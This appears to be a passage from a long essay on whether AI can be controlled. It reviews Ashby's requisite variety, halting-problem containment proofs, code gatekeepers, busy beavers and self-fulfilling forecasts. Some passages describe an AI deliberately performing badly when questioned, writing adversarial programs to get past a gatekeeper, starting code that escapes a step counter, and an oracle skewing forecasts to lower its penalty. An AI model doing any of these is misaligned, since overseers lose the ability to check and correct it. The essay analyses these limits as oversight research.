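Later versions of the theorem cover uncertain systems and noisy channels. *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels* (2012) proves that if engineers know a system's parameters too loosely, no controller can stabilise it at any data rate. But *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) constructs a controller that needs only finitely many bits to stabilise a system whose growth varies unpredictably from step to step. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity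 for stabilization* considers channels so noisy that they can never deliver even one bit with certainty. Over such a channel, the probability that an unstable system strays beyond a given distance falls no faster than a power of that distance. This is much slower than under a bell curve, so any guarantee about large excursions is weaker.

### Requisite variety and the good regulator

Two older results, both from the psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, appear more often in arguments about AI. The first is the law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956). It can be illustrated with a table in which a disturbance selects the row, the regulator sees the row and selects a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. If the table has 12 rows and 3 columns, and no column contains the same outcome twice, each outcome occurs at most three times,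 so the regulator cannot reduce the possible outcomes to fewer than four. In logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* also subtracts a term for buffering, the passive absorption of disturbances, as by insulation in a house.

Von Wendt and Ellen cite the "good regulator" theorem against AI control. Conant and Ashby presented the theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how scattered they are, as low as possible. If a regulator sometimes responded to the same state of the system in two ways that led to different outcomes, shifting probability towards the more likely outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. An optimal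 regulator's responses to a given state must therefore all lead to one outcome, and a designer can discard all but one of them. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call that rule a model.

This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby say that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are needlessly complicated. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the rule may assign the same response to every state, in which case it hardly models anything. Low entropy also requires only that outcomes be consistent, even if they are bad, so an autopilot that flew every aircraft into the sea would count as optimal.

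Researchers have tried to repair the theorem. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, says that the original holds only in limited settings and offers a version based on how much a regulator simplifies the record of what happens. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. This interpretation applies even to a thermostat, and the model it attributes to the regulator need not match the true environment.

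### What capable agents must have learned

Newer theorems reach a stronger conclusion from stronger premises. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a model of cause and effect. The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can reach any of them from any other. The agent must pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices alone then reveal the probability P of every transition in the environment, with an error of at most

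√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an even chance and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for sequences of 11 subgoals and 0.07 for sequences of 101.

The proof is a method for extracting the model. An experimenter asks the agent to try an action 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, getting a given result at most r times or getting it more than r times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches from one goal to the other at about r = 30, the result has a probability of about 0.3. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. An agent that cares only about the next step need not have learned such a model. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under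 Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

These theorems apply to agents with many goals, so they do not show that an overseer whose only goal is to keep an AI within set limits needs a full model of the world or of the AI. They apply more naturally to the AI itself. Richens and colleagues infer that no agent can be reliably capable over long horizons in a domain that nobody can learn to model, so the limits of prediction restrict the AI as well as its overseers. They also suggest that overseers could extract a capable agent's world model and use it to check the agent's plans. This would require the agent to perform as well as it can when questioned, because deliberately performing badly would break the theorem's premise.

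### People overseeing fast AI systems

Ashby's results are often used to argue that an overseer must be as complex as the system it oversees, but that conclusion depends on the assumption that no column of the table contains the same outcome twice. The assumption may be reasonable if every difference in the AI's behaviour matters. If the aim is only to keep the AI switched off, the only outcomes are off and on. Cutting the power gives "off" in every row, so one response deals with any number of disturbances. Aims between these two need an intermediate variety of responses. Limits on what an AI is permitted to do reduce the number of rows in advance, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar case that overseers need not review every action or understand every computation.

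Even when the target is coarse, a controller needs an action that works in time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off switches and rollbacks may fail with AI agents, and that some of what agents do is irreversible. Chin and colleagues include speed in Ashby's requirement, calling it temporal variety. They also argue that the actions a controller can take count only if it will take them. By that standard, an off switch adds nothing if nobody would dare to use it, or if staff have disabled it, as at Chernobyl.

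People can leave the fast corrections to computers. The X-29's pilots chose where to go while computers kept the aircraft stable. Automatic monitors could similarly watch an AI from moment to moment while people set its limits, but people would then depend on the monitors. The X-29 carried three digital channels and three analogue backups of a different design, because identical channels can share a design error. Monitors built from the same model as the AI they watch could likewise share its errors.

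To calculate a bound like the X-29's for human oversight, someone would first have to specify which quantity must stay within which range, then measure how fast an error in it grows without correction. An error that grows exponentially at rate p is e^(pτ) times larger after a delay of τ. A ten-minute delay adds about 12 per cent to an error that doubles every hour, but multiplies one that doubles every minute by about a thousand. The delay includes the time people take to notice the error, understand it, decide what to do and act. The calculation would also need the rate at which reviewers can issue useful corrections and the largest error from which they can recover. Some AI errors may fade on their own and others may do all their damage in one step, and Bode's integral would not give a useful bound for either kind.

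*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats human feedback in training as a channel of limited capacity and derives a minimum error that more data cannot remove. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) estimates that one comparison between two answers supplies about one or two bits. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) adapts the data-rate argument to AI agents and holds that regulation fails if corrective signals arrive below a minimum rate.

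*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tests Ashby's requirements on AI models that grade other models' work. A score from 1 to 5 can carry at most 2.32 bits, and the scores in the experiment carried 1.56. The accuracy of the reports, rather than the number of bits, predicted which kind of feedback worked best. A judge with about two-thirds of the relevant variety did almost as well as one with all of it. The feedback loop scored −0.120 when the judge saw none of an instruction's constraints, +0.042 when it saw 63 per cent of them, and +0.048 when it saw them all.

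*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human reviewers' attention as a budget that runs out. In its modelling, which used scored data and no human subjects, a guard program that refers 500 actions a day to a tired reviewer can give worse results than one that refers five. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the same failure "oversight saturation" and adds that it can begin long before any visible accident. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies Ashby's law of requisite variety to argue that a one-off audit cannot regulate a fleet of agents that keeps producing new behaviour, but notes that this is not a proof.

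*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring, as standard, how long errors go undetected. It also cites early field data from Pan and colleagues, who studied 86 deployed systems and found that 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. In another study it cites, two systems of nearly equal accuracy needed people to review 39.2 and 29.6 per cent of their work to reach the same reliability, so accuracy alone does not show how much oversight a system needs. These figures measure the overseers' workload. To measure how fast the damage from an uncorrected error grows, experimenters could plant a small error in an agent's work and record the damage at each later step.

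## The halting-problem proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained

Engineers can work out how much Bode's integral limits a particular aircraft by measuring that aircraft. The best-known argument from logic against the possibility of controlling AI involves no measurements. It starts from a theorem about all computer programs, which Alan Turing proved in 1936, and its conclusion is that nobody can contain a superintelligence.

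### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, from a program's code and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year could stop later.

Turing proved that no program can solve this problem in every case. Suppose that one could, and call it D. Given the text of any program p and any input x, D finishes and correctly reports whether p stops on x. A programmer could then use D to write another program, G. Given the text of a program p, G runs D to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text. If D reports that p stops, G enters an endless loop. If D reports that p runs for ever, G stops.

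When G is run on its own text, it loops forever if D's answer is that G stops, and it stops if D's answer is that G runs forever. Either answer is wrong, so D cannot exist.

For each candidate D, the proof constructs one program that D gets wrong. It does not show how many other programs D gets wrong, or whether a different method could decide that one correctly. Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. But no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it will never stop. If one existed, someone could solve the halting problem by running that procedure alongside any program and waiting until either the program stopped or the procedure confirmed that it never would.

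### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that any property of a program's behaviour is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it.

Suppose, for example, that a checker could tell whether any given program correctly adds two numbers. Take any program M and any input w, and write a wrapper that runs M on w, ignores the result, and then adds the two numbers it was given. The wrapper adds correctly if M stops on w, and otherwise never reaches the addition. Checking the wrapper would therefore show whether M stops on w. No program can determine that for every M and w, so the checker cannot exist. The same argument works for other properties.

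Rice's theorem applies to questions about a program's behaviour, not its text. Anyone can check how long a program is, or whether it contains an instruction to send email. Such checks can sometimes settle a question about behaviour. For example, if a language has only one instruction for sending email, a program without that instruction will never send any.

### The containment proof

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. Containing it requires two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks R if the result is "true" and lets it run if the result is "false".

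They then define a program, HaltHarm(T, I), that runs a program T on an input I and, when T has finished, calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people. They say T itself can do no harm because it is isolated from the outside world, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops on I. If Harm gave the right answer for every program and input, applying it to HaltHarm would solve the halting problem. So no such Harm function exists, and Control cannot work without one.

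Alfonseca and colleagues also say that Harm would have to simulate R. The proof does not depend on this claim, and programmers often don't need to run a program to establish what it cannot do.

So far the argument rules out only a checker that is right about every program. To apply the argument to a superintelligence, the paper also assumes that the machine can simulate any program on any input and can call HarmHumans(). Under that assumption, harm is undecidable even for one fixed machine, because no procedure can tell for every state of the world whether that machine will do harm.

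This makes the theorem stronger, but it also makes the machine a strange one to want to contain. A machine that will run any program and let the result trigger a harmful action is plainly unsafe, since some input will make it do harm, and we can see this without solving the halting problem. The proof also assumes that T can run without affecting the outside world. If such isolation is possible, an engineer can use it too, and can let an AI run any program that has no way to call HarmHumans(). Isolation is harder in practice, because people read what an AI writes and act on it.

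The theorem also falls short of the paper's title in a second way. It requires control to allow every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. A controller that blocks everything is perfectly safe but useless, and according to the paper, complete isolation would sacrifice the benefits of a superintelligence.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that computer scientists deal with other incomputable problems, such as checking source code, by accepting approximate answers. For containment, they write, the best case would then be an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", which rules out certainty but not a low risk. They also observe that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee that a phone app won't start a nuclear war, and that none has. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but say that computability theory cannot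 settle whether it would be. Their doubt is reasonable, because a low error rate over all programs offers little protection if a hostile AI can choose the program.

### A proof about one program

Proofs about particular programs are possible even though no procedure works for every program, just as Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, which is entirely predictable. The Centre disagreed with the many press reports that took the original paper to show that nobody can design a complex AI without unintended consequences.

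Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this. They say formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. In their view, nobody could restrict a machine in this way and still expect it to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER replies that these problems are not arbitrary either, so an AI could surpass people at every task they face without running arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but picks the ones that serve some purpose. CSER grants that AI systems may still be hard to predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

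CSER is right that a theorem about all programs does not prevent a proof about a particular one. It suggests that designers build an AI that never runs arbitrary code, but this is harder to apply to an agent that writes and runs new code. The designers will not have seen that code. They need a rule for deciding which new programs may run and a way to enforce it, and CSER does not propose one.

### Parts that always stop

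Melo and colleagues propose building AI only from proven parts, but they also describe a way to get a guarantee from a part that has been proved only to always halt. The designer adds a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output. When the judge rejects an output, the system returns a stock answer that the judge is known to approve. Everything the system returns therefore passes the judge, however the model inside works. The method takes extra computing time and loses some accuracy.

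The model has to stop because a judge cannot assess an output that never arrives. A language model writes until it produces a marker that ends the text. Nothing guarantees that it will produce one, so operators cut it off after a fixed length. An AI agent adds an outer loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Melo and colleagues warn that this loop may have no guaranteed end, and that a judge designed for single outputs cannot guarantee that the whole sequence is acceptable. A series of acceptable steps can still have an unacceptable result. They also warn that agents able to write and run their own code could escape the limits their designers set.

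Their main remedy is a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. Another is a reward that shrinks over time until continuing is no longer worthwhile. The reward is a weaker safeguard because it works only if the system pursues it, and it is uncertain whether a system will pursue its intended goal. A counter outside the model avoids that problem. But a program that the AI starts on another computer may keep running after the counter has stopped the AI, so the counter must cover every place where new code can run.

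Even then, stopping is only a precondition for safety. Melo and colleagues say that forcing a system to halt makes it decidable whether the system is aligned, but does not make it aligned.

### A gatekeeper for new code

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies the agent that writes its own code. An AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper must support each decision with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. It knows the rules exactly and can take as long as it likes. For three simple rules, the results are:

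| Rule | Can it confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program performs a forbidden operation, a record of its run up to that step proves the violation, but no finite record proves that the program will never perform one. Secrecy is harder to check because two outputs that match so far may differ later, and an output that has ended looks the same as one that is slow. For the last rule, a program that answers today's request may not answer tomorrow's, and a request still waiting may be answered later.

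Pérez-Acle proves the result about forbidden operations with the construction from Alfonseca and colleagues, and adds an example that is easier to picture. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, though it is true of every such number below 4 × 10¹⁸. In the example, a short program tests the even numbers in order and performs the forbidden operation if it finds an exception. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so no gatekeeper can certify the program as safe today.

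A gatekeeper can still refuse to run it. Pérez-Acle separates the programs a gatekeeper must admit from those it merely may admit. The gatekeeper can work perfectly if there is a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and no forbidden one. Some existing systems work like this. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run in the core of an operating system, admits only those it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, whoever submits a program must attach a proof that it is safe, and the gatekeeper only has to check the proof.

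Such a gatekeeper also rejects infinitely many safe programs, including one only slightly longer than the gatekeeper itself. This may be less of a problem than it seems for an AI that writes code, because there is usually another way to do the same job. For instance, if the gatekeeper cannot verify that an open-ended search is safe, the AI can resubmit it with a maximum number of steps. The theorem does not settle how often this works in practice.

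Gumbau Mezquita is more pessimistic about gatekeepers. He argues that a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, so its own reliability cannot be verified either. He also proves that for any bounded checker of a certain kind, some changing system breaks the rules at every stage and still passes every check. But the checkers in that proof only test systems, approving any that behaves well on a finite set of inputs. A proof checker reads the code and can refuse a program that has passed every test. It can also be a small, fixed program, because the AI has to find the proof.

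Gumbau Mezquita accepts that proof-carrying code can work, although it blocks safe actions whose proofs are too complex. He adds that a system which starts running its new version before the check is complete runs without a certificate until the check finishes. Making the system wait would prevent this but slow it down.

The more serious limitation is in what the rules can forbid. Pérez-Acle says that his forbidden operation is a specified event, not a model of harm. A gatekeeper can prove that a program never deletes a file or opens a network connection, but no single instruction corresponds to misleading a reader or helping someone build a weapon.

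### Finite computers

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, but real computers have a finite amount. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it runs for more than 2^m steps without new input, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. Strictly speaking, every question about such a machine's behaviour is therefore decidable. For example, running it for that long shows whether it will ever do something forbidden.

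The number of steps soon becomes impractical, though. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need two weeks to run 2^80 steps, roughly the number that Melo and colleagues regard as tractable. It would need 40,000 years to run the 2^100 steps for 100 bits of memory, which is about enough to hold a dozen letters.

Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always avoid running the program. Suppose that every program must stop within T steps. Any checker that always gives the right answer must take about T steps for some short program. It must also have about as much memory as the programs it checks. Unlike the bounds that rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

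Perfect advance checking therefore remains impractical even when memory is finite, but an operator can still limit how long a program runs. The operator can run it for up to T steps in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world, and block the forbidden operation if the program attempts it. This takes about as much computation as running the program, which the operator wanted to do anyway. The Ethereum network similarly limits the computation that each transaction may use. A checker can also be faster than the sandbox if it sometimes gives no answer.

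Gumbau Mezquita has a different objection to the finite-computer reply, based on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem says that no procedure can list all the statements of elementary logic, which describe objects and the relations between them, that are true in every finite arrangement of objects. For any program, one can write a statement describing a complete run of it, from start to stop, on a grid of time steps and memory cells. Some finite grid fits the description if and only if the program stops. A procedure that listed the statements true in every finite arrangement could therefore be used to list the programs that never stop, which is impossible.

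He concludes that restricting AI to finite machines does not help, because a self-modifying AI could become any of infinitely many finite systems, and no procedure can decide in general whether a safety property holds for all of them.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only if the system's size has no upper limit. If the AI can never use more than a fixed amount of memory, it can turn into only finitely many systems, and the difficulty is again how long checking would take. Even without a limit, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every safety property. Some properties, such as the limit on the cat detector's output, are easy to prove for systems of any size.

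Gumbau Mezquita also argues that even one fixed system may take too long to check. He writes that, in the worst case, no method is faster than exponential unless two classes of problem, P and PSPACE, are the same. This claim is too strong, because if the classes differ, the hardest of these checks cannot run in polynomial time but could still run faster than exponentially.

### Random programs and hostile ones

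Pérez-Acle also ran simulations to measure how often undecidability causes trouble in practice. He generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated computer, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. A test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if nothing forbidden had happened by then. He checked the test's results only against conclusive evidence, such as the program stopping or returning to an earlier state, and left programs without such evidence out of the error counts.

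About 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe. Most of these broke the rule almost at once, typically between the second and sixth step. The longer the programs were, the more violations a short test missed, but a slightly longer test caught nearly all of them:

| Steps in the test | Unsafe 24-instruction programs that the test approved |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

The test missed two unsafe programs across all eleven lengths at 64 steps, and none from 128 steps onwards. A separate run covered all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a smaller version of the language, and every violation began by the sixth step. Methods that approve a program only on conclusive evidence cleared 98.2 per cent of these programs as safe and were never wrong.

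For the secrecy rule, the test wrongly refused up to 0.37 per cent of the programs that kept the secret, however long it ran. Each refused program published the same endless sequence at different speeds, so its two outputs had different lengths at any cut-off. These errors make the gatekeeper less useful but do not let a leak through.

The results were very different for programs written to defeat a particular gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle tried eight gatekeepers, each with eight time limits. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven were always wrong, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction. The Goldbach program passed every test up to a million steps. A similar program, based on the false conjecture that every square number is below a million, failed at step 1,001.

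He concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. That is fair for random programs, but it may hold less well for code written by an AI. Ordinary software often waits for a date or a message before doing anything important, so a brief trial would miss more. Leaving out the programs he could not settle may also make the problem look rarer than it is, since they are likely to include the hardest ones. And an AI trying to get past its gatekeeper would write adversarial programs. A gatekeeper that approves whatever passes a short test would be a poor safeguard against such an AI, but one that requires a proof would reject any program without one.

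### Busy beavers

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of containment with the busy beaver, a problem about very small Turing machines, which are programs that read and write symbols one at a time on an endless tape. A machine with n states and two symbols follows a table of 2n rules. The busy beaver number for n is the largest number of steps that any such machine takes before stopping, counting only machines that eventually stop when started on a blank tape. Anyone who knew this number could tell whether a given n-state machine ever stops on a blank tape by running it for that many steps. No procedure can calculate the number for every n, because it would then solve the halting problem.

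When Alfonseca and colleagues published their paper in 2021, nobody knew the maximum number of steps a five-state Turing machine could run before halting. The record was 47,176,870 steps, by a machine that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found in 1989, but nobody had determined whether about 40 other machines would ever halt. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that if the behavior of such small machines is so hard to determine, a superintelligence's would be even harder.

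An online group of mostly amateur researchers settled the five-state case in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (The bbchallenge Collaboration, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) enumerates 181,385,789 machines, decides whether each one stops, and shows that the 1989 record was the maximum. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the whole proof.

No universal method exists, so the group's contributors wrote a series of programs, each able to settle whether the machines in a large family stop. Most of these programs search for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops. Lorenz's proof that solutions to his weather equations stay within a bounded region has the same form, as do many proofs that software is safe. All the programs failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual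 proofs. One of the two hardest was Skelet #17, which had fitted none of the known categories before *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) proved that it never stops.

Six states are much harder. By 30 October 2026 contributors had narrowed one list to 1,303 undecided machines, or 608 if equivalent machines count once, according to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page. They have relied on AI far more than they did for five states, and the wiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that they settled 100 machines in February alone. But some of the rest may stay open for a long time. In June 2024 contributors found that one machine, named Antihydra, encodes a question similar to the Collatz problem, which has been open since the 1930s. The Collatz problem asks whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when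 it is odd. Probabilistic arguments suggest that Antihydra never stops, but nobody has proved it.

CSER wrote that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Antihydra's outcome may yet turn out to be provable, but it shows that a program with twelve rules can be very hard to predict even though nobody designed it to be. Other six-state machines do stop, but only after more steps than any computer could run, so no test could show that they stop. In 2022 Pavel Kropitz found one that runs for more steps than a tower of fifteen tens (10 to the power 10 to the power 10, and so on), as Aaronson recounts in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*.

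Deciding whether machines halt one at a time must also fail at some size. According to a social media post by theHigherGeometer (2026), the smallest known machine whose halting cannot be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics has 549 states. Any modern AI program is far larger, but size alone does not make a program undecidable, since a program with a million instructions and no loops always stops.

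Finding the sixth busy beaver number is also harder in one way than an engineer's task, because researchers must determine whether every six-state machine halts, including Antihydra. An engineer who cannot tell whether a design is safe can reject it and look for another.

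## Forecasts that change what they forecast, and agents smarter than the forecaster

Turing's proof depends on a program that receives a prediction about itself and does the opposite. A person who is told a forecast of their own choice can do the same. MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, imagines an observer who knows every detail of someone's brain, can calculate without limit, and wants to forecast whether that person will choose porridge or prunes. If the observer shows the person the forecast, reading it changes the brain it describes, and the person can follow it or defy it. If the observer revises the forecast to allow for this change, reading the revised version changes the brain again, and so on without end. But if the brain is deterministic and the observer keeps the forecast secret, it can be exactly right. MacKay credits the underlying point to the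 philosopher Karl Popper, who published it in 1950.

The argument applies to simple machines as well as people. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst replaces the breakfast eater with a box that has a red light and a green light. The box turns on the green light when it receives the forecast "red", and the red light when it receives "green". Both possible forecasts are therefore wrong once the box receives them, but a bystander who sees "red" go in can write "green" in a notebook and be right. The argument does not require chaos, because, as Dorst points out, an engineer can build the box so that small errors in the forecaster's data do not affect the box's behaviour.

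In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) argued that a forecast can fail even if the forecaster keeps it secret. Suppose an agent wants above all to prove the forecaster wrong, knows everything the forecaster knows, and has time to work out what follows from it. If the information implies that the agent will choose porridge, the agent works this out and chooses prunes. So the information implies either the wrong choice or no choice at all. Scriven compared this to Gödel's theorem on unprovable statements, because further information makes new forecasts possible but always leaves some choices unpredictable.

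In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson reply that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the forecaster and the agent can both finish their calculations. The forecaster has to work through the agent's calculations, which include the agent's reconstruction of the forecast, while the agent has to work through the forecaster's, so how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. If only the forecaster finishes, the forecast is right, and if only the agent finishes, the forecaster has to guess. For every forecaster there may be some agent it cannot predict, but Scriven needed a single agent that no forecaster can predict. An agent with no limit on its calculations would meet that requirement, but Lewis and Richardson deny that such an agent is possible even in principle.

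This makes the agent predictable in principle, but it is little help to the overseers of an AI that can calculate more than they can. It also doesn't help a forecaster who has to announce the forecast, since the agent then doesn't need to work it out. Scriven's own paper gives a more useful limit on the agent. The agent can choose only among the options it has, so the forecast that it will take one of them cannot fail. An overseer who removes a dangerous option can announce that the agent won't take it, and the agent can't falsify that forecast even if it tries.

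### Forecasts that come true when published

Scriven thought that agents could defeat percentage forecasts as easily as yes-or-no ones. If the forecaster says that an agent will pick from the first half of a list r per cent of the time, the agent can do so 100 − r per cent of the time. But this rule fails when the forecast is 50 per cent, because the agent then does what was forecast.

Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani had already shown in 1954 that this was no accident. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains their conditions. A correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and depends continuously on the forecast, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

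Suppose that some voters like to back a winner. If a pollster publishes the forecast that a candidate will get a share p of the vote, the candidate actually gets 0.40 + 0.3p. A forecast of 0.50 produces 0.55 and is wrong. The correct forecast satisfies

p = 0.40 + 0.3p

which gives p = 0.40/0.70, or about 0.571. If the pollster publishes 0.571, the candidate gets 0.571.

The pollster can also reach this figure through MacKay's regress. Starting from 0.50, the first correction is 0.05, the correction for the effect of that one is 0.015, the next is 0.0045, and the whole series adds up to 0.071. The regress has no end, but its total is finite, and the pollster can calculate it before publishing anything. In *Reflexive Prediction*, a 1965 reply to a philosopher who had misread their theorem, Grunberg and Modigliani say that this regress originally led people to think correct public forecasts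 might be impossible.

The corrections do not always shrink. If an agent acts with probability 1 − p when the forecast is p, a forecast of 0.6 leads to 0.4, which leads back to 0.6. A correct forecast still exists, at 0.5. On a graph of the outcome against the forecast, the curve starts at or above zero on the left and ends at or below one on the right, so an unbroken curve must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. A single yes-or-no choice, like that of MacKay's breakfast eater, has no such curve, so a correct forecast may not exist. The curve for an election has small steps, because votes come in whole numbers, but in a large electorate this hardly matters unless many voters change their minds at the same point.

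Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster must know people's whole response to the forecast, including how far they will believe it, and may never learn this. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when markets face uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

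Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removes the need for continuity and for knowing the response in advance. The forecaster publishes many forecasts, observes the outcomes, and then adopts a rule that chooses at random among the forecasting rules already tried. This rule's forecasts match the outcomes on average and pass a chosen list of other statistical tests. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trials.

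Such a success can be worth little. For example, an agent might act whenever the forecast probability that it will act is below 0.5, and refuse otherwise. No single forecast can be right. But if a forecaster announces 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half, the forecasts average 0.50 and the agent acts half the time, so the average is exactly right. Yet anyone who knows how the agent works can do better by assuming that it will do the opposite of what each forecast favours. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass every test of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The method also learns by publishing forecasts and seeing how they turn out, so it is no use when one wrong forecast could be catastrophic.

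### When forecasting becomes steering

Some situations have many correct forecasts. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as when drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy, from "trackers", who do the same as others, as in a bank run. If depositors are all trackers and fully believe a forecaster, a forecast of a run causes one and a forecast of calm prevents one. Either forecast would come true, so the forecaster cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. If instead a forecast of a run with probability p makes a run happen with exactly that probability, every forecast is accurate on average. A forecast of 0.5 leaves the outcome uncertain, while a forecast of 0 is always right and keeps the bank open. By choosing which forecast to publish, the forecaster controls the outcome, whether or not anyone intends it.

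This matters for an oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. Suppose a candidate's chance of winning is now 0.40 + 0.3p, where p is the chance the oracle announces, and the oracle's trainers penalise it by the square of its error. The honest, self-consistent answer is still 0.571. But the oracle gets the lowest average penalty by announcing 0.625, although the chance is then only 0.5875. Overstating the chance moves it further from 0.5, which makes the result easier to predict. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, propose training the oracle so that it gets no credit for its influence on the outcome. This removes the reward for exaggerating and leads the oracle back to the self-consistent answer. It does not determine which answer the oracle gives when several are self-consistent, and that choice is what matters for a bank.

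### Two forecasters in one universe

A forecast can be impossible even when nobody is trying to defeat it. The physicist David Wolpert proved this in a very general setting, first in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) and then more simply in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). He treats any device that observes, predicts, remembers or controls as something that someone can set up with a question and that ends with the answer yes or no. The device "infers" a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some way of setting up the device guarantees a correct answer to "does the quantity have this value?"

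Wolpert's first theorem is that every inference device has something it can't infer. For example, no device can correctly answer whether its own answer will be no, because both yes and no would be wrong. Adding more devices and a supervisor to choose among them doesn't help, because the whole group counts as one device and is subject to the same limit.

The second theorem concerns two devices, which Wolpert calls Bob and Alice. Bob is asked whether Alice is answering yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob is answering no. To be right, Bob must give the same answer as Alice. But then Alice is wrong, because if both answer yes, Bob isn't answering no, and if both answer no, he is. So no two devices can each infer the other's answers. The theorem assumes only that the devices are independent, meaning that the question put to one never restricts what the other can be asked. It doesn't depend on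 chaos or quantum uncertainty, and it holds even in a finite universe and for devices more powerful than any computer.

The theorem forbids only mutual inference, so one device may still infer the other, and in a group of independent devices one may infer all the rest. An overseer could be that device, although a more capable AI might be better placed. The theorem also rules out a guarantee that covers every question, but it gives little indication of how many questions cause trouble. Wolpert shows that when one device can infer another, there are at least three yes-or-no quantities that the second cannot infer. These quantities need not concern safety, and Bob and Alice could still be right about each other nearly all the time.

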